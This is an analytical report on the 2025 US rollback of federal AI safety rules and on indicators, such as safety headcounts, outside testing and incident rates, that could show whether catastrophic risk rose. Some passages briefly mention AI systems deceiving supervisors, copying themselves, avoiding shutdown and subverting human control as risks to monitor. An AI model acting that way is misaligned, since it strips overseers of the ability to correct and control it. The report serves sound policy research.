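# Indicators that could show whether the 2025 US deregulation of AI raised catastrophic risk

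## What did the United States deregulate in AI in 2025?

In 2025 the United States federal government revoked, weakened or tried to block rules on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These measures, called the 2025 deregulation in this report, began on January 20, when President Donald Trump started his second term and revoked Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's main order on AI. They ended in December with an order against state AI laws. Critics say the deregulation made a catastrophe more likely. Defenders say it did not, or that it made the country safer by keeping American companies ahead of Chinese ones. The two sides also disagree about how much regulation there was to remove.

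In this debate, catastrophic risk is the probability of mass deaths, very large economic damage or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk comes from misuse. For example, a person with no training in biology might use a model to make a biological weapon. Another part comes from loss of control, as when a model escapes human oversight by deceiving its supervisors. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) included both dangers in its definition of the models that most concerned the Biden administration.

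Most of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their developers test them for dangerous abilities, and several have written policies that name capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards against misuse, theft or harmful behavior. If tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer might train it to refuse such requests, monitor how customers use it, and tighten security around its weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy. Biden's order classed a model with a dangerous ability as dangerous even if its developer had added safeguards.

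### Binding and voluntary rules before 2025

Axios (2024) reported that Trump would inherit little AI regulation. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and the Biden administration had relied mainly on voluntary commitments from companies. Most of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, applied to the government itself. *AI tug-of-war*, an analysis of the order's repeal by the law firm Baker McKenzie, counts 150 requirements on more than 50 federal agencies and other public bodies.

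Section 4.2 was the chief exception. It instructed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful models with potentially dangerous abilities. A company had to disclose three things:

- its current and planned training of such models, and the security around that training;
- who held the weights, and how the company protected them;
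- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous or unwanted behavior, and the steps the company had taken in response.

Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the third item covered any tests the company had run of the model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

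The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Operation counts measure the size of a training run rather than the danger of the resulting model, so they were only a rough stand-in for a capability threshold. Section 4.2 required only reporting. Models did not have to meet any standard, and companies did not need permission to release them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the order did not impose consequences on businesses that failed to comply.

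Commerce began to enforce the duty under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. On January 26, 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, and three days later the White House (2024) announced that developers now had to share their safety test results. In September, Commerce proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, that would require companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. The Biden administration left office without issuing the final rule.

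Almost everything else was voluntary. The US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements the companies had chosen to sign in 2024. The institute did not depend on Biden's order for its existence, because Commerce had created it under its own older powers, according to ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from an advocacy group. Sixteen leading companies had also made promises on matters such as independent security testing, and NIST had published guidance that developers could follow or ignore.

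Another binding measure was a rule the Biden administration published in its final days. According to BTW Media, it expanded worldwide licensing for advanced computing chips and added controls on the weights of certain closed models. The rule affected who abroad could obtain American technology and had little to do with how developers tested models in the United States. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

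| Measure in place or planned in January 2025 | Legal force | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs, weight security and test results | Binding | Ended with the order on January 20, 2025 |
| Quarterly reporting schedule | Proposed only | Never became final |
| Reports by cloud companies on foreign customers training large models | Proposed only | Stalled in the regulatory freeze of January 2025 |
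| Export licensing for chips and some closed weights | Binding | Commerce declined to enforce it from May 2025 |
| Government testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models | Voluntary | Continued under a renamed institute |
| Safety promises by sixteen companies | Voluntary | Outside the scope of the revocation |
| NIST guidance on AI risk | Voluntary | Survived, subject to review |

### The measures of 2025

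Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, within hours of taking office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th of 78 items and does not mention AI risk. The stated reasons concern diversity programs, the border and climate policy. Axios (2025) reported that agencies had already carried out much of the order but that the duty to share safety test results was "now gone." Trump also signed a general freeze on new regulations that day, which stopped the proposed reporting rules.

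Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) set a replacement policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. According to ARI, career officials in this position usually stop taking on new work and resume normal operations only once the new administration has reaffirmed a program.

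On June 3, 2025, the Commerce Department turned its AI testing institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute had never had the power to impose standards. Its new task list kept voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The list's examples of "demonstrable risks" are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and do not include loss of control.

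The administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23. The plan, available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), starts from the premise that the private sector must be free of "bureaucratic red tape." It recommends that agencies find and repeal rules that hinder AI and consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money. It also recommends reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations for theories of liability that burden innovation. The plan encourages open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, and developers cannot recall them once released.

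Other parts of the plan are more cautious. They recommend that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and that the Defense Department's research agency fund work on understanding and controlling AI systems. The plan also goes further than Biden did on biological weapons. Biden's order required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, and suggested that a supplier's own attestation could serve as proof. The plan calls for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on frontier risks but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025), in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation*, read the same document as a turn away from oversight and toward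 "aggressive deregulation." Parts of the text support each reading, but because the plan consists of recommendations, the text alone can't settle which is right.

The states were the remaining source of binding rules. Supporters of a lighter regime tried to have Congress impose a moratorium on state AI laws, and the attempt failed in the summer of 2025. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute credited a much broader and more diverse coalition in favor of regulation. In December Trump turned to an executive order, which, as The Next Web (2026) explains, does not itself preempt, repeal or invalidate any state law. (To preempt a state law is to override it with federal law.)

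### The dispute over the word "deregulation"

The legal record strongly supports the view that little changed. One binding duty on frontier developers disappeared, a reporting requirement that Commerce estimated covered at most 15 companies. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded," since agencies had already written the reports it called for. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI and a supporter of the new administration, called the order too long but declined to name anything harmful in it. ARI, which favored keeping the testing institute, judged that the repeal's immediate impact was limited.

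That case is weaker for the years after 2025 than for the day of the repeal. Commerce expected more companies to exceed the reporting threshold as the technology advanced, although it could also have changed the threshold. A rule that covered almost no models in September 2024 could therefore have covered many frontier models by 2026. Companies also had to report training they were only planning, which would have given officials some advance warning. It is hard to say how useful that warning was. The Inquirer noted that the public knew little about how the confidential exchanges worked in practice.

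Critics add that companies respond to the rules they expect as well as those in force. A developer deciding how many people to assign to safety testing in 2025 would have considered whether the government was likely to demand the results in 2026. The administration's own Action Plan says that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime." If so, removing the order changed what developers had reason to prepare for, even where it changed no current obligation. Carvao (2025) similarly took the renaming of the institute as a shift in priorities from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation and speed.

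This argument is plausible but easy to overstate. Signals matter less to a company that already wants what they concern, and ARI records that Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon had all joined a coalition asking Congress to make the testing institute permanent by law. The institute also kept testing models after it was renamed. Finding out whether expectations changed anyone's conduct would require evidence beyond the wording of executive orders.

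Alondra Nelson, who helped shape Biden's AI policy as a White House science adviser, objects to the word "deregulation" for a different reason. In *The mirage of AI deregulation*, Nelson (2026) argues that the administration takes one of the most interventionist approaches to technology in a generation and merely calls it deregulation. Her examples include federal investment in private firms, immigration controls, the direction of research funding and the effort to override state laws. Nelson is right that the government did not withdraw from the AI industry. But a government can intervene heavily in who owns AI companies and whom they hire while doing little to check whether their models are dangerous, and only those checks bear directly on catastrophic risk. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* more precisely identifies a "deregulatory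 core" in the administration's proposals for Congress, which it finds narrow but consequential: states would lose the power to regulate the development of frontier models, and no federal rules would replace theirs.

"Deregulation" is an accurate term for what happened in frontier safety if it covers planned rules as well as rules in force. Any effect on catastrophic risk would have come mostly from the government no longer receiving some information, developers no longer expecting certain rules, and states hesitating to pass laws.

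The policy changed before these effects could play out undisturbed. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called a sharp change from the earlier approach. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes more continuity, because companies can still choose whether to participate. But the same analysis mentions that the administration required Anthropic that spring to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. By late June, according to The Next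 Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), AI executives were calling the improvised system worse than anything Biden had proposed.

The period to evaluate therefore runs from January 2025 to about spring 2026. Any safety work companies did in autumn 2026 fell under a different policy, even though the binding reporting requirement had not returned.

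## What would count as evidence that catastrophic risk rose?

No AI catastrophe has happened since January 2025, but this is weak evidence that the deregulation was safe. Catastrophes are so unlikely in any given year that almost everyone expected a quiet period, including people who think the policy was dangerous. A catastrophe would also have been weak evidence that the policy was to blame.

A likelihood ratio shows how weak the evidence is. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same observation if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, one below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. Multiplying the odds a person gives a claim by the ratio produces their updated odds. Someone who thinks a claim is as likely as not starts with odds of 1 to 1. An observation with a ratio of 3 raises those odds to 3 to 1,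 a probability of 75%.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of an AI catastrophe was 0.5% a year and that the deregulation doubled it to 1%. This would be a serious change, raising the chance of a catastrophe over a decade from 4.9% to 9.6%. But the chance of two years without a catastrophe is 98.0% at the higher risk and 99.0% at the lower one, so two such years would be very weak evidence against the doubling, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.99. Someone who was 50% confident that the deregulation had doubled the risk would be 49.7% confident after those two years.

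Waiting longer helps very little. Each year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds that the policy doubled the annual risk, from 0.5% to 1%, by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. It would take about 595 such years to cut those odds to a twentieth of their starting value. Ruling out a tenfold increase, from 0.5% to 5%, to the same degree would take about 65 years. AI changes too quickly for any estimate of annual risk to hold that long.

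A catastrophe would also be weaker evidence than it seems. In the example, a catastrophe is twice as likely in a given year if the policy doubled the risk, so the ratio is 2, and someone who was 50% confident that the policy doubled the risk would become 67% confident. Investigators could learn much more from how the catastrophe happened. They might find, for instance, that the attackers used a model whose alarming test results the developer would have had to report under Biden's order. But that evidence would arrive too late to be of much use.

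### The steps between policy and catastrophe

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem, since reactor meltdowns are too rare for their probability to be estimated by counting them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a rare failure into events that are easier to observe. The analyst starts with an event such as a loss of coolant, then draws branches for whether each safety system works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives an estimate of how likely a disaster is, even if it has never happened.

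This method works when engineers can list the main ways a machine might fail. As Jackson and colleagues point out, that is a poor assumption for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings and which can fail in ways that hide the error. For AI, breaking the problem into steps is more useful for deciding where to look than for calculating a total risk. In the case of the 2025 deregulation, there are four steps:

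1. The federal government removes rules, or makes future rules less likely.
2. Developers and government agencies change their conduct. A developer might assign fewer people to safety, for example, or release a model with less outside testing.
3. Safeguards fall further behind capabilities.
4. A catastrophe becomes more likely.

The third step compares two things that are both moving. Safeguards could improve every year while risk still rose, because capabilities improved faster.

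Useful indicators have to come from the first three steps, or from smaller incidents that resemble a catastrophe. Changes in conduct appear early and are easier to connect to a policy, but they may never lead to harm. Incidents are closer to the harm but have many other causes. Doubt also compounds across the steps, so a person who is 60% confident in each of the three links between the four steps should be only about 22% confident in the whole chain.

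Defenders of the deregulation expect lighter rules to speed up American developers, faster development to preserve a lead over China, and that lead to make the world safer. A fair test also has to include indicators of these effects, because otherwise it could only find that risk rose or stayed the same.

### What makes an indicator informative

An indicator needs a baseline from before 2025. A researcher who begins counting safety staff in 2026 can learn which developers have the fewest, but not whether the number fell.

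The researcher also has to say in advance which way the indicator should move. Otherwise almost any result will seem to fit. A rise in reported AI incidents could mean that models have become more dangerous or that people have become better at reporting. *CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models come up with informative forecasting questions, uses an equation that enforces some discipline here. Let p be someone's current confidence in a claim and q the probability that a certain sign will appear. Let p1 be the person's confidence if the sign appears and p0 the confidence if it does not. Then:

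p = q × p1 + (1 − q) × p0

Suppose a critic is 50% confident that the deregulation raised risk, sees a 20% chance that developers will cut their safety teams, and would become 70% confident if they did. By the equation, the critic's confidence must fall to 45% if they don't. Anyone who would treat cuts as evidence that risk rose must therefore treat stable teams as at least some evidence that it didn't. The equation also shows why a dramatic sign can be a poor indicator. If the sign has only a 1% chance of appearing, an observer who watches for it will probably learn almost nothing.

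A good indicator has a likelihood ratio well away from 1, meaning that the sign is much more likely, or much less likely, if the claim is true than if it is false. People easily overlook the second probability. Suppose developers had a 30% chance of cutting the share of their staff who work on safety if the deregulation weakened their incentives, and a 20% chance if it didn't. The ratio is 1.5, so seeing the cut would move someone from 50% to 60% confidence that the incentives had weakened. Many of the signs people cite in this debate are probably no stronger than that.

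Indicators should also be hard to manipulate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, discusses this problem as Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people start optimizing for it. Its examples concern tests of AI capability. Meta, for instance, submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released. Developers could similarly manipulate measures of safety by relabeling ordinary product work as safety research, or by giving an outside tester two days with a model and calling it independent evaluation.

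Even honest measurements can later look wrong. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts can change the events they describe. If figures from 2025 showed safety work collapsing and the government intervened in response in 2026, the intervention might avert the danger. Someone looking back might then mistake the warning for a false alarm.

Finally, an indicator needs a known link to severe harm. Researchers can easily measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, but this matters for catastrophic risk only if the test includes requests that would help a serious attacker who could not get the same help elsewhere. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of defining acceptable risk in a way that is meaningfully tied to harms, so most indicators are weakest on this requirement.

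### How weak signs combine

Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Five independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of 1.5^5, or about 7.6. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that catastrophic risk had risen would then put the chance at 88%.

The signs must be independent. Suppose that a developer's safety team shrinks, its safety researchers publish fewer papers, its test reports get shorter, its contracts with outside testers lapse and several senior safety staff resign. If all five happened because the company moved money from safety to data centers, they are all evidence of the same decision. The first sign provides most of that evidence, and the combined ratio stays near 1.5. More signs of the same decision could not raise the combined ratio above the ratio for the decision itself.

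Real cases fall between these extremes. To handle them, Jackson and colleagues describe a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which others. An analyst can use it to avoid counting the same cause twice and to update estimates as new test results or incidents come in. However, the results depend on the numbers put in, and experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated ones.

The calculation also has to include contrary signs. One sign with a ratio of 0.5 cancels most of the effect of two signs with ratios of 1.5 each. Critics and defenders of deregulation will both become too confident if they collect only the signs that support their view.

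### Existing proposals for monitoring AI risk

For *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly shift the participants' views on AI risk. A panel of eight superforecasters then estimated how informative each answer would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. On average, the questions that would resolve in 2030 were nine times more informative than popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. The exact figure deserves little weight because the panel was so small, but it does suggest that the AI questions that attract the most attention are often not the informative ones.

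*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of people who were worried about AI and people who were skeptical of the danger. The two groups mostly found different questions informative. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. Both groups cared whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics would become more worried after such a finding, and the worried group would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without one.

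It will be hard to settle the argument over deregulation with a short list of indicators. A drop in alignment research, for example, might alarm people worried about catastrophic risk without persuading skeptics. Direct evidence of what models can do would be the most persuasive to both sides, but it doesn't show whether a policy made the models more dangerous.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions on a public forecasting site, has the same gap. Forecasters estimate the chance that AI will reduce the human population to fewer than 5,000 before 2100, then estimate it again assuming that each of four earlier events does or does not happen. Their answers show how much each event would change their estimate, but not how much the 2025 deregulation changed the probability of that event. Sarma and colleagues recommend filling this gap by having forecasters estimate how outcomes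 would differ under different policies, since a single probability doesn't help officials choose between them.

The same RAND report proposes five areas to monitor:

- how well AI reasons about unfamiliar problems;
- how much AI research is automated;
- how much economic value AI produces;
- how much companies spend on computing;
- how well AI performs tasks that matter to national security, such as hacking and biology.

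These areas mostly concern capability, which is only half of the third step in the chain, so they would look much the same whether safeguards were keeping up or falling behind. Sarma and colleagues also advise against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that trigger a set response, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without a dramatic change in policy. That advice is sensible for responses, but it is still worth saying beforehand what a result would mean, because that is the best protection against explaining it away later.

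Other proposals come closer to measuring safeguards. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They suggest 14 metrics, including the number of researchers, how companies divide their computing power, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. They stress that no single metric is enough. For example, a shrinking research team could mean that a company cares less about careful work, or that AI now does part of the job.

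Some developers' own policies could supply similar measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) separates key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for the level of risk, from key control indicators, which track safeguards. A model's score on a test of bioweapons knowledge could be a risk indicator, and the share of attempted misuse that a filter catches could be a control indicator. If every developer had published both since 2023, researchers could fairly easily check whether safeguards fell behind the risks after January 2025.

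Companies hold much of the relevant information and have commercial reasons to keep it private. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends "evidence-generating policy," or rules that produce the information later decisions will need. It favors a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release, but argues that policymakers should also use modeling, historical comparisons and adversarial testing rather than wait for observed harms.

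The deregulation ended developers' duty to report test results, which made this kind of evidence scarcer. A lack of alarming reports after January 2025 is therefore less reassuring than it would have been before, but it doesn't show that anything went wrong.

International indices are easier to find, but they measure governance rather than catastrophic risk. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses public information to examine 24 countries on 22 indicators, covering governance arrangements such as laws, institutions and standards. It finds that fewer than 30% of the countries have fairly stable systems for reporting incidents and near misses. Critics of such indices complain that they count laws and strategies without checking what these achieve. An unenforced law can score as well as one that prevents accidents, and a useful private practice may not count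 at all.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese distinguishes between what regulators do, how the companies they regulate behave, and whether the underlying problem gets smaller. Governance indices mostly cover what regulators do. Such an index could record the undisputed fact that Biden's order ended in 2025, but that alone would not show whether companies changed their behavior or catastrophic risk rose.

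### Three positions and their predictions

Indicators can settle a dispute only where the two sides expect to see different things. There are three main positions on the 2025 deregulation.

The first possibility is that deregulation raised catastrophic risk. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes a version of this case against what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," the idea that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race and write the rules afterward. Abiri, a law professor, argues that this strategy makes sense only if three assumptions are all true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and the security gained from the lead outweighs the dangers of hasty deployment.

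Abiri rejects all three. On one popular ranking, the top American model led its closest Chinese rival by 9.3% in January 2024 but by only 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure. Regulation can also speed things up. After Congress reformed the US drug regulator's review process, the median review time for a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. As for security, Abiri argues that a race without rules removes protections against biological weapons, such as screening DNA orders and evaluating dangerous models. In the longer run, it could push developers to deploy systems that nobody can control or recall.

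The argument is strongest against the claim that safety rules must make a country lose its lead, and less convincing as an account of what happened in 2025. The evidence on the cost of regulation comes mostly from other fields, such as finance, medicine and environmental policy, and Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do slow an industry down. US policy also doesn't fully fit the general picture. For example, Trump's Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of DNA screening, and Biden's order had never required a model to pass a safety test.

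The shrinking lead is also a problem for Abiri's case, because if Chinese developers can match American models within months, American rules alone can delay a dangerous capability only by months. Abiri answers that countries need to coordinate, and that China already regulates AI more heavily than Americans tend to assume. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while they assessed its security. This is a good reply to people who think China's AI industry is unregulated, but if coordination is needed, the benefit of American rules depends partly on the Chinese government's decisions.

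Others argue that the deregulation lowered risk. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without any sign that China would do the same. A more careful version of the argument is that someone will build very powerful AI, and the world will be safer if American companies get there first. Those companies could let defenders repair software flaws before a rival's model exploits them. Safety researchers also need access to the most capable models to study how they fail. Sarma and colleagues, who don't take this side, acknowledge that premature regulation could cripple defensive uses of AI, and that the harm it does is easy to miss because nobody can count the innovations that were never pursued.

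This position holds only if the deregulation increased the American lead and that lead made people safer. If companies used the lead to release products sooner, rather than for defense or safety research, that would meet only the first condition.

The remaining position is that the deregulation hardly mattered, mainly because the law changed so little for frontier developers. On this view, how safe AI is depends mostly on competition, technical progress and companies' own beliefs.

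These positions usually appear as general arguments rather than as forecasts. The predictions in the table follow from the reasoning behind each one.

| Indicator | Deregulation raised risk | Deregulation lowered risk | Deregulation hardly mattered | Where the predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of developers' staff and money that goes to safety | Falls below its earlier trend | Holds steady or grows with revenue | Follows its earlier trend | All three allow total safety spending to rise |
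| Outside testing before release | Covers fewer models, or gives testers less time and access | Continues, with a focus on national security | Continues much as before | The last two positions predict nearly the same thing |
| Delay between dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Gets longer | Gets shorter | Shows no break in 2025 | Nowhere |
| Serious incidents | Rise faster than the use of AI | Rise more slowly than the use of AI | Rise in line with the use of AI | All three allow the raw count to rise |
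| State AI safety laws | Fall, or states hesitate to pass them | Fall, or states hesitate to pass them | Survive, and states keep passing them | The first two positions predict the same thing |
| US lead over China | Gains little that lasts | Grows, or lasts longer than it otherwise would | Follows chips and investment | The first and third positions predict nearly the same thing |

Raw totals are nearly useless as evidence because AI companies and their user numbers grew so quickly after 2024 that safety budgets and incident counts could both have risen under any policy. Each figure has to be divided by a measure of size, such as total research spending or the number of users, before it can be evidence for one position over another.

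The survival of state laws is an unusual indicator because it mainly measures how large the deregulation was. If federal pressure stopped states from regulating frontier AI, the policy was more likely to have had an effect, whether good or bad. If the laws survived, it is more plausible that little changed. Neither result would show whether the laws made anyone safer.

The US lead over China mainly tests the argument made by defenders of deregulation. If the lead did not grow, they lose part of that argument, although they could still say that it would have shrunk faster under Biden's rules. If it did grow, they would still have to show that the larger lead reduced the danger and came from lighter regulation rather than better chips.

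The rate of serious incidents and the delay between capabilities and safeguards separate the three positions most clearly, but both can change for reasons other than deregulation. Better reporting would raise the incident rate even if AI had become no more dangerous, and a sudden jump in capabilities would lengthen the delay even if no rules had changed.

Each of the three positions could also be right about a different danger. Lighter rules might have made it easier for a lone attacker to misuse an American model while helping the United States defend itself against Chinese hackers. Some indicators would then show higher risk and others lower, and averaging them would hide the disagreement. Whether overall risk rose would depend on how likely and how severe each danger was, which none of the six indicators measures.

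## Are developers putting less staff and money into safety?

Nobody outside the companies can say whether developers moved resources away from safety after January 2025. The main public count of safety staff dates from March 2026, and no comparable count exists from before the deregulation. Data on research papers go back further, but the trends differ between companies.

Developers may have stopped expecting the government to demand test results and therefore shifted money from safety staff to product engineers. If so, safety's share of resources should have fallen below its earlier trend during 2025 and early 2026.

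Companies also have commercial reasons to pay for safety work, since business customers want models that follow instructions and an accident can ruin a product. Any effect of the deregulation should therefore have been largest at the developers that care least about safety, and an industry average could easily fail to show it.

Researchers could test the hypothesis with seven measures, all of which can also move for other reasons.

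| Measure | What it records | What could change it without a change in safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| Safety headcount | People whose main job is safety | New job titles for the same work |
| Share of staff | Safety headcount divided by all employees | Hiring more salespeople |
| Budget | Spending on safety salaries, computing and outside contracts | A higher share price, which makes stock awards more expensive |
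| Share of computing power | Chip time that goes to safety research and monitoring | A surge in customer use of the models |
| Share of publications | Safety papers divided by all papers | More secrecy about commercial research |
| Job postings | Vacancies that a company advertises | Filling posts through private contacts |
| Departures | Safety staff who resign or lose their jobs | Growth in the number of staff who could leave |

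### Counting safety staff

In the March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson tried to count the people who work on making AI safe. Olson found about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. The four companies employed more than 11,000 people, so about 3.4% of their staff worked full-time on safety.

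Olson called the figure a rough estimate, and Mentat notes that it came without a counting method or a definition of a safety role. Alignment researchers, policy staff, testers who attack models to find weaknesses and moderators who ban abusive customers could all count. If a company of 4,500 people had 200 safety staff, counting 100 of its moderators as well would raise the share from 4.4% to 6.7%. Security engineers are harder to classify because they protect model weights from thieves, which is a safeguard against catastrophe, but also protect payroll records.

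The combined figure also hides large differences between companies. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If xAI had dismissed all its safety staff, the share for the four companies would have fallen by less than 0.03 percentage points. But a developer with so few safety staff probably has weak reasons of its own to employ them, so official pressure might matter most there.

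*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) provides the closest figure from before the deregulation, a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.) That estimate covers one company and a narrower group than Olson's, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. It also suggests that late 2024 would be a misleading starting point for OpenAI, because later growth in safety staff might only make up for earlier losses.

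The number of safety staff and their share of the workforce can also move in opposite directions. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a critical blog post, put OpenAI's workforce at about 4,500 in March 2026 and reported a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. In a hypothetical case where safety staff grew from 200 to 250 during that expansion, their number would rise by 25%, but their share would fall from 4.4% to 3.1%. Keeping the share constant would require about 356 safety staff.

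Whether the number of safety staff or their share of all staff is more useful depends on the work. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes roughly the same number of people whatever the company's size, so the number matters more. Monitoring for misuse takes more work as the number of customers grows, and research into new dangers has to keep pace with the researchers who create new capabilities. A company could add safety staff and still fall further behind on these tasks.

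Anthropic has grown even faster than OpenAI planned to. Its workforce rose from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took its figures from the company's registration filing for its share sale. Anthropic's safety staff would have had to grow about 5.6-fold to remain the same share of its workforce, which would be difficult for any specialized team.

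Outside estimates of a company's size can also be unreliable during such rapid growth. Olson (*Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*) put Anthropic's staff at roughly 2,000 in February 2026, while Intelligibberish put it at about 1,500 a month later. A team of 100 would be 5% of the first estimate and 6.7% of the second.

### Job postings and research papers

Job postings suggest where companies want to grow. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, examined openings in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

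These figures fit a shift toward products, but they don't show a shift away from safety. Denain and Hutcheson do not report a safety category, and their comparison begins after the deregulation had started. A larger share of openings in sales also means a smaller share for other departments. If safety had kept the same share of non-sales openings, its share of all openings would still have fallen by about a sixth at Anthropic and an eighth at OpenAI. Fast-growing revenue is enough to explain hiring more salespeople, regardless of government policy.

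Job postings are also an imprecise measure of hiring. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one posting might lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 vacancies could be large and growing or might not exist yet.

*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated personal analysis, used Anthropic's coding tool to sort 708 vacancies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic had the most safety openings, including some for machine-learning engineers on the team that builds safeguards into its products. OpenAI's safety openings were mostly for traditional security, and it advertised none on its alignment team. That could mean the team had no money to grow, had enough people, or recruited privately.

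The analysis put sales roles at about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, about ten percentage points above Epoch AI's figures. Different dates or categories could explain the gap. Still, sales jobs are fairly easy to recognize, and counts of safety jobs would probably be less reliable because those jobs are fewer and harder to define.

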